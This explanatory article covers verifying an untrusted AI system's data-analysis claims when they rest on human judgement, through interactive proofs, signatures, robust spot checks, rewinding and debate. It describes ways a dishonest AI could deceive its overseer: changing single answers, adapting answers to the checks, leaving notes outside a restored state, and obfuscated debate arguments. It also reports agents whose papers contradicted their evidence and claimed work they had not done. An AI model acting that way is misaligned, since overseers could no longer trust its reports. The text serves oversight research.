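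To calculate the 29, the overseer needs every label. Ten million complaints need 24 variables, and at a random point practically every label has a nonzero weight. The tax official could calculate a value like this in one pass over the payments because each record included its amount, but a complaint doesn't include its label.

The overseer can't ask the judge for f(5, 7) either, because the judge reads complaints and no complaint is numbered (5, 7). If the overseer asks the AI system, it will answer 1, which is correct for the system's own table.

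### Results that hold with any oracle

A result about computation relativizes if it remains true when all parties can query the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. One half of IP = PSPACE relativizes because a computer with limited memory can still explore every conversation between a prover and a verifier by making the verifier's oracle queries itself.

The other half relies on arithmetization, which has rules for AND, OR and NOT but none for a judge's answer. Let J(x₂, x₃) be the judge's answer about the complaint at position (x₂, x₃). The formula x₁ AND J(x₂, x₃) becomes x₁·J(x₂, x₃), and after the challenges 57, 20 and 3 the verifier needs J(20, 3).

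In 2025 the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute proposed a rule of thumb, quoted in *How to Avoid Debate*, that an interactive proof result has to relativize, meaning it holds for every oracle, to be relevant to AI safety. The team's reason is that the verifiers are people. An overseer can ask a person questions, but can't write the person down as a circuit of logic gates and evaluate that circuit at elements of a finite field. Guan and colleagues add that nobody knows what abilities future AI systems will have, and a result that relativizes doesn't depend on what they are.

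The team presents the rule only as a heuristic for messy settings where the verifier is something like a human. Other methods are available if a program can check the answer, as in the greatest common divisor experiment. The team would welcome an exception, because methods that don't relativize are often more powerful. It also considers the condition necessary but not sufficient. An oracle that both parties can question represents human intuition and its limits, but not the limits of the AI system's own intuition.

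Without these restrictions, the rule would exclude using sumcheck on the tax office's payments, even though no step there needs human judgement and catching a false total is useful oversight.

### One changed answer

Perhaps a cleverer protocol could do without the extension. For exact counts, no such protocol can save much of the judge's time.

Let L be the number of complaints, and suppose the AI system claims only that the number of safety complaints is odd. A protocol that verifies exact counts can also verify this claim, because an exact count is either odd or even. Suppose the claim is true, and the overseer accepts it after asking the judge q questions. Now change the judge's answer about one complaint, chosen at random. The claim is now false, but a dishonest system can send the same messages as before. Unless the overseer asks about the changed complaint, it sees the same messages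 and the same answers, so it accepts. The chance that it asks about that complaint is at most

q/L.

With ten million complaints and 100,000 questions, the false claim passes at least 99% of the time. If true claims always pass, the overseer needs about 6.7 million questions to reduce the soundness error to 1/3.

The argument holds for any amount of computing power the overseer has and any number of rounds. Questioning a second AI system doesn't help if the two systems collude, because both can keep giving the old answer. An honest second system could point out the changed complaint, which is how debate avoids the problem.

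The argument assumes that the overseer can't predict any of the labels. In practice, many complaints have obvious labels. If the overseer is certain of the labels for 95% of the complaints, such as those about late deliveries, L falls to 500,000. Reaching the same soundness error then takes about 333,000 questions, or well over a year of the official's time.

### The impossibility theorems

A random oracle answers every new question with fresh coin tosses, which makes all labels unpredictable. Two groups of researchers studied interactive proofs with random oracles in 1990 and later combined their work in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1994).

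Chang and colleagues proved that with a random oracle, IP is smaller than PSPACE with probability 1. Their test problem is whether the oracle answers 1 to an odd number of the 2ⁿ questions of length n. A computer with limited memory can go through the questions one by one and remember only whether the number of 1s so far is odd. A verifier has time for only a tiny fraction of the questions, but changing a single answer changes the result. If n is 60 and the verifier asks a million questions, it finds the changed answer with probability below one in a trillion.

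"The Random Oracle Hypothesis Is False" extended Fortnow and Sipser's result about coNP from one specially built oracle to almost every oracle. The hypothesis, proposed by Charles Bennett and John Gill, held that relationships between complexity classes are the same without an oracle as with almost every oracle. IP = PSPACE is a counterexample because it is true without an oracle but false with almost every oracle.

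One weak kind of interactive proof works with every oracle. Chang and colleagues showed that interactive proofs cover all of PSPACE if true claims only have to pass with probability above 1/2 and false claims with probability below 1/2, even if the margins are tiny. In their protocol, the verifier asks for the state of the computation at its midpoint, tosses a coin to choose a half, and repeats this until one step is left to check. Sumcheck improves on this coin-tossing method. For the complaints, the method amounts to asking the judge about one complaint at random.

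Cryptography doesn't get around the problem. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) studies arguments, which only have to be sound against provers with limited computing power. It uses the random oracle model (ROM), in which all parties can query the same random function. The paper proves that for some computations with t steps, the verifier must query this function a number of times proportional to t. The verifier could repeat the whole computation with t queries, so a prover can reduce the number of queries by at most a constant factor.

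Limiting the prover's computing power doesn't help, because the dishonest prover in the proof needs hardly any more than an honest one. The dishonest prover runs the honest prover's program and changes one of the oracle's answers before the program receives it.

A second theorem covers claims that something exists, such as a string of t bits that passes t tests by the oracle. The prover can prove such a claim by sending the string itself, and no protocol works with substantially shorter messages, even if the verifier can ask many more than t questions.

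### Algebrization

*Algebrization* (Aaronson and Wigderson, 2008) studied what happens if the verifier can also query a low-degree extension of the oracle. A theorem that one complexity class contains another algebrizes if it stays true for every oracle and every low-degree extension of it, when the larger class can query the extension and the smaller class can query only the oracle.

IP = PSPACE algebrizes in this sense. If a computer with limited memory can solve a problem with the help of an oracle, then the problem has an interactive proof in which the verifier can query the oracle's extension. The protocol is almost the same as Shamir's, except that when the verifier reaches a term such as J(20, 3) in the last step, it queries the extended oracle for the value. Aaronson and Wigderson mainly wanted to show the limits of such techniques, and they proved that no technique that algebrizes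 can settle whether P equals NP.

*How to Avoid Debate* gives a protocol in which the verifier asks the oracle only one question, however many the program asks. It assumes that the oracle itself is a low-degree polynomial. Suppose the oracle's answer to x is x², and a program asks it about 3 and 5. With arithmetic modulo 101, the protocol works as follows:

1. The AI system commits to a polynomial for the questions, G(X) = 2X + 1, which is 3 at X = 1 and 5 at X = 2. It also commits to one for the answers, F(X) = 4X² + 4X + 1, which is the square of G(X).
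2. It proves that the program gives the claimed output with these questions and answers.
3. The overseer picks a random point, such as X = 10. The AI system shows that G is 21 there and F is 37.
4. The overseer asks the oracle about 21. The answer is 441, which is also 37 modulo 101, so the overseer accepts.

If the AI system had changed the second answer from 25 to 26, its F would be a different polynomial of degree at most 2 and could match the square of G at no more than two of the 101 points. To construct F, an honest AI system may also have to ask the oracle about points that the program never uses.

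An oracle that could answer such questions about complaints would make the AI system's help unnecessary. Aaronson and Wigderson point out that the multilinear extension at (1/2, …, 1/2) equals the average of the whole table, so one question is enough to get the count. Modulo 101, 1/2 is 51, because 2 × 51 leaves remainder 1. For the four complaints, f(51, 51) is 26. Multiplying by 4 gives 104, which is 3 modulo 101, the correct count. Supplying the multilinear extension is therefore at least as hard as counting. Extensions of higher degree don't always allow this shortcut, but a table has many of them, and everyone would have to use the same one.

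### Who could supply the extension?

The operator of a database could calculate its low-degree extension at the point the overseer needs. *How to Avoid Debate* notes that any database can become a low-degree oracle in this way. If the agency's analysis looks up products in a recall register with a million entries, the register's operator can calculate the extension at a given point with about 20 million multiplications, which takes a fraction of a second. But the operator would have to offer this as a new service, because ordinary databases only look up records. The overseer would also have to trust the operator to calculate correctly and use the right version of the data.

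A web search is much harder to extend. A query of 100 characters has about 800 bits, so a table of all possible queries would have 2^800 positions. The results also vary with time, place and user. An archive could save a fixed copy of the pages to serve as a database, but a proof would then apply only to that copy.

A language model with known weights is a program, so it doesn't have to be an oracle. The agency could make such a model its judge and ask for a proof of each label. If each complaint has 200 tokens, one proof could cover about 20 complaints. At Sable's price of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, proving all ten million labels would cost about $31,000, and one processor core would need more than three months to check the proofs. The agency would know that the model had produced these labels, but not whether the official agreed with them.

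If the provider keeps the model's weights secret and offers no proofs, the model is an oracle again. A language model turns words into lists of numbers, so it could process a mixture of two complaints. But sumcheck needs the value, at that mixture, of a low-degree polynomial that agrees with the model's labels, and the model's output wouldn't be that value.

A human judge could make up a number for the complaint at (5, 7), but sumcheck works only if the answers at all such points fit one low-degree polynomial. To give the right values, the judge would first have to label every complaint, the 42 years of work the agency wanted to avoid.

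The agency could instead train a classifier to imitate the official. In slides on their impossibility theorem, Barbara and colleagues note that an oracle that is easy to predict causes no difficulty, because the parties can learn it and then use ordinary proofs about the learned program. But a classifier that agrees with the official on 98% of complaints still disagrees on 200,000 of them, so a proof could give the exact count of the classifier's labels and still differ from the official's count by up to that many. *How to Avoid Debate* leaves open whether there are protocols for a broader class of learnable oracles.

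### Signed answers

The judge could also sign every answer. A digital signature is a short string that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that signatures make it possible to verify any computation that uses an oracle.

The judge returns each label with a signature covering both the complaint and the label. The AI system then proves that it has a valid signature for every label it used, and that the program gives the claimed output with those labels. Checking signatures is an ordinary computation, so a general proof system can handle it without consulting the judge. The argument about one changed answer no longer works, because the dishonest system would need a signature for the old label and can't forge one.

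Signatures also protect confidential data. Chiesa and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to convince a partner that a secret molecule has certain properties without revealing its structure. They proved that without signatures, verifying some claims of this kind requires revealing the secret, even if the verifier can do far more work than the original computation.

Suppose test results are random and a company claims that some molecule passes every test. A dishonest company could choose a structure at random, pretend it had passed, and otherwise behave like an honest company. The partner could discover this only by asking for the tests on that structure. To catch the lie reliably, the partner must therefore ask for the tests even when the company is honest, which requires knowing the structure. Debate has the same limitation. If the laboratory signs its results, the partner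 can instead check a proof about the signatures, and the structure stays secret.

The overseer has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the key private. For a database or a language model, the signer can be trusted hardware that computes the answers. A human judge still has to answer every query the program makes, so signatures save time only for the overseer. They are most useful when people do the labeling anyway, for example when the agency's staff classify each complaint as they close the file.

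A person, unlike a function, can also give different answers to the same question. An official might label a complaint a safety matter on Monday but not on Friday. If the AI system can ask twice, it can collect both signed labels and choose which to use. The agency would therefore need a register of complaints already labelled, so that the official never signs two labels for the same one.

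## What can an untrusted system still prove about results that rest on judgement?

Signatures help only after someone has made every judgement. An AI system can do without them if its claim would still hold with a few wrong judgements. Suppose the consumer agency only wants to know whether more than a million of the ten million complaints are about safety, because it would then have to review its product rules. The AI system answers yes and hands over its labels, which mark 1,204,417 complaints as safety matters. If the true number is a million or less, at least 204,417 of those labels are wrong, or about 2% of all the labels. Spot checks easily find errors that common.

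### Robust computations

A program that asks an oracle questions is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the answers are changed. *How to Avoid Debate* introduced this condition in July 2026. The impossibility theorems don't rule out results for robust programs because they rely on programs whose output can change when a single answer changes.

If 1,204,417 complaints really are about safety, the answer to the agency's yes-or-no question stays the same when any 204,416 labels are changed, so ε is just over 0.02. Changing even one label changes the exact count.

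Programs often use earlier answers to choose later questions. The agency's program might find the product with the most safety complaints and then ask the official a thousand further questions about it. Changing an answer can therefore change later questions, so the definition of robustness considers changes one round at a time. Someone changes a few answers in the first round, the program chooses its next questions based on the changed answers, and the oracle answers those questions correctly. Someone then changes a few of the new answers, and so on. The program is ε-robust if no set of at most εℓ changes across all rounds alters the final output.

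If more than a fraction ε of the answers is wrong, t random checks miss every error with probability below (1 − ε)^t, so the overseer has to check more answers when ε is smaller. The table gives the number of checks needed to bring this probability below 5% and below 2^−41, about one in two trillion. Guan and colleagues use the stricter limit in their experiments.

| ε (roughly) | Example of a finding | Checks for 5% | Checks for 2^−41 |
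|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Most complaints are about late deliveries, when 80% are | 9 | 80 |
| 0.001 | Most complaints are about late deliveries, when 50.1% are | 2,995 | 28,405 |
| 0.000001 | Fewer than 50 complaints report a death, when 40 do | 3 million | 28.4 million |

At 30 seconds per complaint, 80 checks take the official 40 minutes and 28,405 take about six weeks. Making 28.4 million checks would take the official longer than labelling all ten million complaints.

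Clear majorities, large differences between groups and averages of scores with fixed limits are usually robust. Exact counts, close contests, rare events, records such as "the most expensive accident" and claims that something never happens are usually fragile. A long analysis can also be fragile if it depends on one early judgement, such as which product the rest of the work should examine.

*How to Avoid Debate* argues that robustness is a natural assumption when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes would overturn doesn't mean much. This is convincing for the share of complaints about late deliveries, but less so for deaths, because the agency cares about every case and the official would rarely misjudge one. The paper's own opening example is a long legal contract in which one bad passage changes the verdict, so the overseer would have to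 check nearly every passage.

The paper also suggests making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by putting each question to several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against a tired official's mistakes, but not against a system that puts all its false answers on the same question. If a finding depends on one label out of L and three people label each complaint, the system has to falsify two labels out of 3L instead of one out of L. That is a smaller share, so the overseer needs more spot checks. Redundancy reduces the number of checks only if the finding rests on many complaints. A general theory of which tasks redundancy can make robust is still an open problem.

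### Fixing the answers before the checks

The simplest protocol in *How to Avoid Debate* for robust programs is an argument, so it is sound only against provers that can't break its cryptography. It has three steps:

1. The AI system runs the program, writes down every question and answer, and sends a hash-tree commitment to the list.
2. It proves that the program, given these answers, asks exactly these questions and produces the claimed output.
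3. The overseer picks about 2/ε random entries. The AI system reveals them, and the overseer puts the same questions to the oracle and compares the answers.

Because the program is robust, any list of answers that leads to a false output contains more than a fraction ε of wrong answers. With 2/ε checks, the overseer's chance of missing every wrong answer is below 14%, and more checks reduce it further. The system must commit to its list before the overseer chooses which answers to check. Otherwise, it could give correct answers at those positions and convenient ones everywhere else.

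The commitment and the proof become useful when the program does a lot of further work with the labels. For a plain count, the agency hardly needs them. It can ask for the whole file of labels, count them itself and then check a few.

The protocol assumes that an honest AI system can put all ℓ questions to the oracle. Here the oracle is a human official who would need decades to answer them, so the system has to predict the official's labels instead. A single wrong prediction among those the overseer spot-checks would make the overseer reject a true claim.

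The agency could allow for this by tolerating a few disagreements. For example, it could check 1,500 random labels and accept the claim that there are more than a million safety complaints if at most 21 of those labels differ from the official's. A system that mislabels 1% of the complaints would pass about 95% of the time. The claim can be false only if more than 2% of the labels are wrong, so a false claim would pass less than 5% of the time.

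The overseer also has to know that the program is robust, but robustness is defined in terms of the true answers, which the overseer doesn't have. For the agency's question, the margin in the submitted list is enough, because 1,204,417 is far above a million. For a more complicated program, someone has to prove robustness or assume it. The overseer must also have the program itself. *How to Avoid Debate* leaves open how to verify a task when the overseer has no description of the computation.

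### Proofs without cryptography

For robust programs, *How to Avoid Debate* also gives protocols that are sound against provers with unlimited computing power. The table compares these proofs with the arguments, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors and the length of the questions. Here n is the length of the program's input, D is the number of layers in its circuit, d is the number of rounds of questions, and 2^−σ is the soundness error of the proofs.

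| Protocol | Questions to the oracle | Overseer's time | Exchanges of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof, all questions known in advance | σ/ε | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | D |
| Proof, later questions depend on earlier answers | σd/ε | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
| Argument, robust program | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | a constant number |
| Argument, low-degree oracle | 1 | n | log n |

The resources required for the argument with a robust program are given for a soundness error of 1/2, so the overseer would repeat the argument to reduce that error.

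When the program's questions don't depend on any answers, the list of questions and answers can be treated as a dataset that is too long for the overseer to read. An interactive proof of proximity shows that the list is close to one that leads to the claimed output, which is enough because the program is robust. At the end, the overseer has to get a few entries of the list from the AI system. It checks the answers by asking the oracle, and it uses the layer-by-layer protocol to check that the program really asks those questions. The protocol works here because the questions can be computed without the oracle.

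Doing without cryptography means more work for the overseer. With ten million labels and an ε of 0.02, the number of questions grows only with 1/ε, which is 50, but the overseer's other work grows with ε times the number of labels, which is 200,000, multiplied by the number of layers. The overseer can reduce this other work by asking more questions. A program that tolerates 2% wrong answers also tolerates 0.02%, so ε can be lowered to 0.0002, which changes the 50 to 5,000 and the 200,000 to 2,000.

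A dishonest system has more room to cheat when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose toasters have 5,000 safety complaints and kettles have 4,990, and the program asks a thousand further questions about whichever product has more. Changing a dozen labels would put kettles first. A proof of proximity tolerates a dozen wrong labels, so it would accept further questions about either product. The system could wait to see which entries the overseer asks for, and only then decide which product the further questions were about. If there were many close counts like this, it could choose among many sets of further questions.

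To prevent this, the AI system first sends a checksum for each round, calculated from all the entries in that round. Many lists have the same checksum, but no two of them are both close to the correct list. For example, suppose two different lists of zeros and ones each differ from the correct list in at most one place. Two sums are enough to tell them apart: the sum of the entries, and the sum of each entry times its position. If the first sum is the same for both, the lists differ in exactly two places, i and j, where one has 1 and 0 and the other has 0 and 1. Their second sums then differ by i − j, which isn't zero.

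The paper uses 2k numbers from an error-correcting code to allow for k changed entries instead of one. The argument for robust programs doesn't need checksums, because a hash tree commits the prover to the whole list.

The previous section's argument for low-degree oracles can verify an exact count even if the program isn't robust, but not when the oracle is a human judge.

### Restoring a saved state

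In October 2026 Guan and colleagues proposed rewindable interactive proofs, which fix the list of answers without a commitment. An overseer that controls the computer running an AI model can save the model's state and restore it later. The restored model has no memory of anything that happened after the save.

Suppose the AI system has labelled all the complaints and the overseer saves its state. The overseer asks for label 17, notes the answer, restores the saved state and asks for label 4,000. The system can't adapt its second answer to the first question, because the restored state has no record of that question. Each answer depends only on the saved state and the question, so the answers to all possible questions form a fixed list, as if the system had committed to them. The saved state must include any random numbers the system uses, or the same question could get different answers.

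Guan and colleagues prove that questioning several provers separately can verify the same problems as rewinding, but rewinding catches lies more reliably. In the standard conversion to two provers, the second prover confirms only one randomly chosen answer from the first. If the overseer needs 100 answers, its chance of catching a false claim may fall to about 1%.

The AI system also has to show that its output follows from the labels. It encodes the labels and the result of every step of the program in an error-correcting code. The overseer reads a few positions of this encoding, restoring the saved state before reading each one.

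The overseer can use sumcheck to confirm that the labels it requests for spot checks match the encoded data. The system sends the labels, and the overseer multiplies each by a random number and adds the results. Sumcheck reduces the claim that this sum is correct to a claim about one value of the data's multilinear extension. The overseer can then check that value against the encoding.

The overseer has to preprocess the program once. After that, apart from logarithmic factors, its work for each proof grows only with 1/ε and the lengths of the input and output, not with the program's depth or the number of queries it makes. The honest prover's work is roughly proportional to the size of the program. The protocol uses no cryptography and is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

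This fails if the system can store anything outside the saved state. An AI agent that can write to a file or message another copy of itself could leave a note about the first question and read it after the restore. The overseer also has to control the machine. An agency that rents a model over the internet can resend an earlier part of a conversation, but it can't be sure the provider's computers kept no record of what came after.

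### A test with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge is a small classifier that receives only six nonzero pixels of an image and predicts the digit with 59.4% accuracy. The program runs the judge on many random sets of six pixels from the same image and reports whether more than half of the predictions are a particular digit.

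The table shows the median results for four of the ten program sizes. Direct evaluation means running the program without a proof.

| Judge's answers in the program | Answers the overseer checks | Direct evaluation | Overseer's time, relative to direct evaluation | Prover's time, relative to direct evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.06 microseconds | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
| 65,536 | 76 | 15 microseconds | 46 times | 117 times |
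| 4.2 million | 76 | 0.95 milliseconds | 1.17 times | 61 times |
| 67 million | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12 times | 59 times |

The median number of checks stays between 74 and 80 at every size, because the median ε stays between 0.30 and 0.32. The soundness error is below 2^−40. With about seven million answers or more, the overseer's computer also spends less time on the proof than it would on running the program. At the largest size, the prover takes 0.9 seconds, about 60 times as long as direct evaluation.

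These times understate the benefit of the protocol when judgements are slow to produce. The researchers calculated the classifier's answers in advance, so each question to the judge took only a table lookup. If a person or a large model had to produce each answer, the protocol would save the overseer time even on much smaller programs.

Guan and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They selected the first 50 images for which the smallest program accepted the correct digit and had an ε of at least 1/8. The results therefore don't show that a typical image is robust, let alone a typical data analysis. The timings also leave out the time needed to save and restore the prover, although restoring a real model means copying its state.

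They also point out that an overseer could estimate a majority without a prover, by showing the judge about 80 random sets of pixels. The protocol is useful for programs that do more than count the judge's answers or that use them to choose later questions, but the test programs did neither. When the overseer only wants to estimate a share, a prover saves many questions only if the margin is narrow, as in the earlier check on late payments.

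A second experiment used rewinding instead of commitments in Flock, the proof system for batches of hashing steps. This made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster, and its time for the largest batch fell from 19.8 to 10.6 seconds.

Part of the gain comes from not having to hash long messages. The prover can also leave much of the encoding unfinished and complete only the parts the overseer asks for. It can also calculate with smaller numbers, because a live exchange can tolerate a larger soundness error than a non-interactive proof.

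### Debate between two systems

If one wrong label can overturn a finding, a single untrusted system can't save the overseer much work, but adding a second system can if the second one is honest. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers in front of a human judge.

Suppose one system counts 1,204,417 safety complaints and the other counts 1,204,416. The first system gives the count for each half of the file, and the second picks a half whose count it disputes. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after 24 rounds they disagree about a single complaint. The official reads that complaint and settles the debate. Irving and his co-authors showed that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE. This result relativizes, meaning that it holds with any oracle, because the judge only has to answer ordinary questions.

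Cryptographers had already used the same idea for ordinary computations. In refereed delegation, which Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed in the early 2010s, a client gives the same program to several servers, at least one of which is honest. If the servers disagree, the client finds the first step at which their results differ and carries out that step itself. If two systems disagree about the sum of the tax office's billion payments, the client can find that step with about 30 comparisons of their running totals. This catches a system that adds an extra ten million in a single step, an error that spot checks would almost certainly miss.

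Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little of a debate the judge has to read. One debater writes down the value of every gate in a circuit, and the other points to a gate whose value is wrong. The judge reads only that gate's number, its value and the values of its two inputs, which is 33 bits for a circuit with a billion gates. If the result depends on all n bits of the input, the judge has to read at least log₂ n bits, or about 20 bits when n is a million.

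These figures count bits of the debate, not human judgements, and they assume the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the count would change if the judge also had to consult a person about values.

Debate works only if one of the systems argues for the correct answer and is as capable as its opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* calls this unrealistic in many settings, since the overseer may have no system it can trust. Two copies of the same model might make the same mistake, and then neither would point it out to the judge.

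Even an honest and equally capable debater can lose to what Beth Barnes in 2020 called an obfuscated argument, a false argument with so many steps that nobody can find the wrong one. Suppose a dishonest system claims that a 600-digit number is prime. It splits the range of possible factors in half and claims that neither half contains a factor. A quick test shows its opponent that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal a factor, which can be far harder to find. The opponent has to guess which half to dispute, and guess again each time the chosen half is split. After ten rounds, the chance that it has always guessed right is below one in a thousand. The judge could run the test too in this case, but most disputed claims have no such shortcut.

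*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem for arguments that don't depend too heavily on single steps. One system, the proponent, splits its claim into smaller claims and states which of them are true. If the other system, the critic, shows that the result is too sensitive to small errors, the proponent loses. Otherwise the critic picks one of the smaller claims at random, and the debate continues with that one.

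In their example, a modelling assumption counts as justified if most published papers support it, and the proponent claims that two thirds do. If the assumption isn't justified, the proponent must be wrong about at least a sixth of all papers. If the critic checks a random paper from the claimed two thirds, the chance of finding a false claim is then at least 1/4. But if the proponent claims that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, one false claim is enough to change the result, and the critic has to check all 50.

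The sensitivity ρ of the first argument is 4. If a claim has d levels of smaller claims, each with sensitivity at most ρ, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. If each claim splits into 99 smaller ones over five levels, there are 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. If ρ is 4, about 3,100 debates expose a false claim 95% of the time, and the human judge answers one question per debate.

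An ε-robust program has a sensitivity of at most about 1/ε, but the sensitivity can be much lower if the critic chooses well where to look. To check a claim that there are more than a million safety complaints, the critic only has to sample from the 1,204,417 complaints that the AI system marked as safety matters. If the claim is false, at least 17% of those labels are wrong, so the number of checks needed for an error probability of 2^−41 falls from 1,376 to 153.

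The critic doesn't need to know which of the proponent's claims are false. For simple rules such as a majority, an overseer could therefore use a short program as the critic instead of a second AI system.

Li and colleagues prove that, for sensitive arguments, no protocol that treats human judgement as an oracle can do much better. Even with an honest critic, the judge and critic together have to ask the oracle roughly ρ^d questions to find the flaw. In the debate over the exact count, the second system can point to the right half each time only because it has already worked out the labels for all ten million complaints.

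## Which claims in a real AI-written data analysis could be checked?

Real analyses mix exact figures with estimates, sweeping denials and explanations. The following example is invented. An online retailer gives an AI system a billion sales records and ten million complaint texts, and asks why refunds went up last year. The system's report makes six claims:

1. Refunds came to $412,806,317.45.
2. The average order was $6 smaller in the north than in the south.
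3. Each extra day of delivery time goes with 0.6 percentage points more refunds, allowing for price, season and product type.
4. 18% of complaints are about safety.
5. No complaint mentions a fire.
6. A new supplier caused the rise in refunds.

### What the overseer can establish

The three figures from the sales records all come from sums, so the overseer can check them exactly with sumcheck once someone has fixed the records and the formulas. The refund total is the sum of all the amounts after each is multiplied by 1 if the record is a refund and 0 if it isn't. The regional difference comes from two totals and two counts, and the regression coefficient comes from the sums in the normal equations.

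As with the tax office's payments, the overseer needs a prover only for questions that arise after it has read the records, or for a regression with very many predictors.

The safety share depends on someone's judgement of each text. If a reviewer reads 2,000 random complaints and finds 360 about safety, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82/2000) = 0.017,

or about 1.7 percentage points either way. At 30 seconds per complaint, the reading takes about 17 hours. Reducing the margin to half a point would take almost 23,000 complaints, or nearly five working weeks.

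Sampling is a poor way to confirm that no complaint mentions a fire. If a reviewer reads 3,000 random complaints and finds no mention of one, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%, which still allows for 10,000 such complaints. If 40 complaints mention a fire, a sample of 3,000 misses all of them almost 99% of the time. A program can confirm that no text contains "fire", "flame" or "smoke", but it would miss a complaint that a toaster "lit up the curtains". The claim is much easier to refute than to confirm, because a single complaint that mentions a fire refutes it.

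The claim about the supplier isn't the output of any fixed computation. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) excludes questions such as "why are my sales going down?" from its benchmark because they have no single stable answer. The overseer can still check the numbers behind the explanation. Suppose refunds rose from 5% to 9% of sales for products that moved to the new supplier, and from 5% to 6% for the rest. The extra rise of three points can be computed exactly. Blaming the supplier for it assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If the retailer had moved all its electric heaters to the new supplier, a cold winter might explain the difference.

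| Claim | What a check can establish | Overseer's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refund total | The exact figure | One pass over the records, a few minutes |
| Regional difference | The exact figure | Two totals and two counts in the same pass |
| Regression coefficient | The exact solution, apart from rounding | 230 sums in the same pass for 20 predictors |
| 18% about safety | Between 16.3% and 19.7% | 2,000 complaints, about 17 hours |
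| No mention of a fire | At most about 0.1% | 3,000 complaints, 25 hours |
| Supplier caused the rise | The figures behind the explanation | A few more sums, then an experiment or outside knowledge |

### An exact total of the wrong records

A proof shows that a particular program gives a particular output on particular data, but not who chose the question, which records the program leaves out, how it cleans the rest, or whether it calculates what the reader thinks it does.

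Suppose the AI system's program counts a sale as refunded only if its status is "refunded", but southern stores enter partial refunds as "adjusted". The proved refund total then matches the program's formula exactly, but it is too low because it omits the southern stores' partial refunds. No proof system would reject it, because the claim about the formula is true.

The regional difference has a similar weakness. Suppose the north has one store with 9,000 orders averaging $20 and another with 1,000 orders averaging $60. The average northern order is $24, but the average of the two store averages is $40. If southern orders average $30 in every store, the north is $6 below the south by the first measure and $10 above it by the second, and the AI system could prove either number. Ma and colleagues found agents making this kind of mistake. When asked about book ratings by decade, one agent averaged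 the books' average ratings instead of the individual ratings.

Describing the method in words doesn't settle such choices. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked two agents, Claude Code and Codex, to reproduce 72 published coefficients from a study of immigration and support for social policy. Both matched the published numbers exactly when they had the original code. With only a description of the methods, at most about 1% of their results matched exactly. The original study had left out four decisions about the data, including how to treat the number 999,996, which stood for "no answer" in one survey's income column. Different reasonable decisions changed the sample by up to about 1,000 people.

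### How data-analysis agents fail

Two benchmarks from 2026 sort agents' wrong answers by cause. Ma and colleagues tested three agents on 104 questions whose answers were spread over several databases. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, was right on 57% of its attempts. *CODA-BENCH* (2026) sorted 200 failures by hand. The two sets of categories don't match exactly, so the table compares them only roughly.

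| Cause | Ma and colleagues, three agents | *CODA-BENCH*, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code or analysis logic | 57% | 44% |
| Wrong plan or misread question | 31% | 16.5% |
| Wrong data | 11% | 33% |
| Crash, timeout or similar | counted separately | 6.5% |
| No real attempt | 1% | – |

A proof that the agent's program ran correctly would catch almost none of these failures, because faulty code usually runs exactly as written. For example, one agent searched medical records for the word MALE, which also matched FEMALE, so it got patients' sex wrong. Only the crashes and timeouts are failures of execution, and a program that crashes produces no answer to prove. These failures also become rarer as models improve. In *CODA-BENCH* they made up 12.6% of the failures of a weaker model, Kimi-K2.6.

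The proof would catch far more errors if the overseer wrote the formula. An answer from a wrong plan, the wrong table or faulty code would then usually fail, because it would differ from the formula's result. But for most of Ma and colleagues' questions, the formula would need rules for extracting dates or amounts from free text, and writing those rules is much of the work the overseer wanted to delegate.

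The split between plan and code is also uncertain. Ma and colleagues used one language model to classify the failures, and a person who reviewed 30 of its classifications fully agreed with 20. A second model attributed 44% of the wrong answers to faulty code and 42% to wrong plans. Both models attributed only 11% to 13% to wrong data.

### Numbers without a source

Proofs of computation are more useful against reports that misstate what an agent did. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had nine agents each write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. An AI judge compared the resulting 135 papers with the agents' code and logs, and 114 failed its integrity check. The paper didn't match the code in 90 cases, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and the agent claimed work it hadn't done in 68. Many papers had several of these faults. Only two presented hard-coded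 results as computed ones. The newest OpenAI model in the test, GPT-6-Astra, passed on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed.

If every reported number had to come with a proof linking it to a particular run, up to 85 of the 114 failing papers (75%) would have had at least one number without a valid proof. This limit is rough and depends on the judge. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a second AI judge grade 30 of the papers, and it passed twice as many as the first judge did.

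The proof also has to establish what the number measures. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers from these papers by hand. Of the 53 they judged unsupported, 47 appeared in the agent's files, but as the result of something else. One paper reported an overhead factor of 1.57, which was actually a running time of 1.57 seconds. The agent could give a valid proof that one of its programs had printed 1.57, and that proof would not reveal the error.

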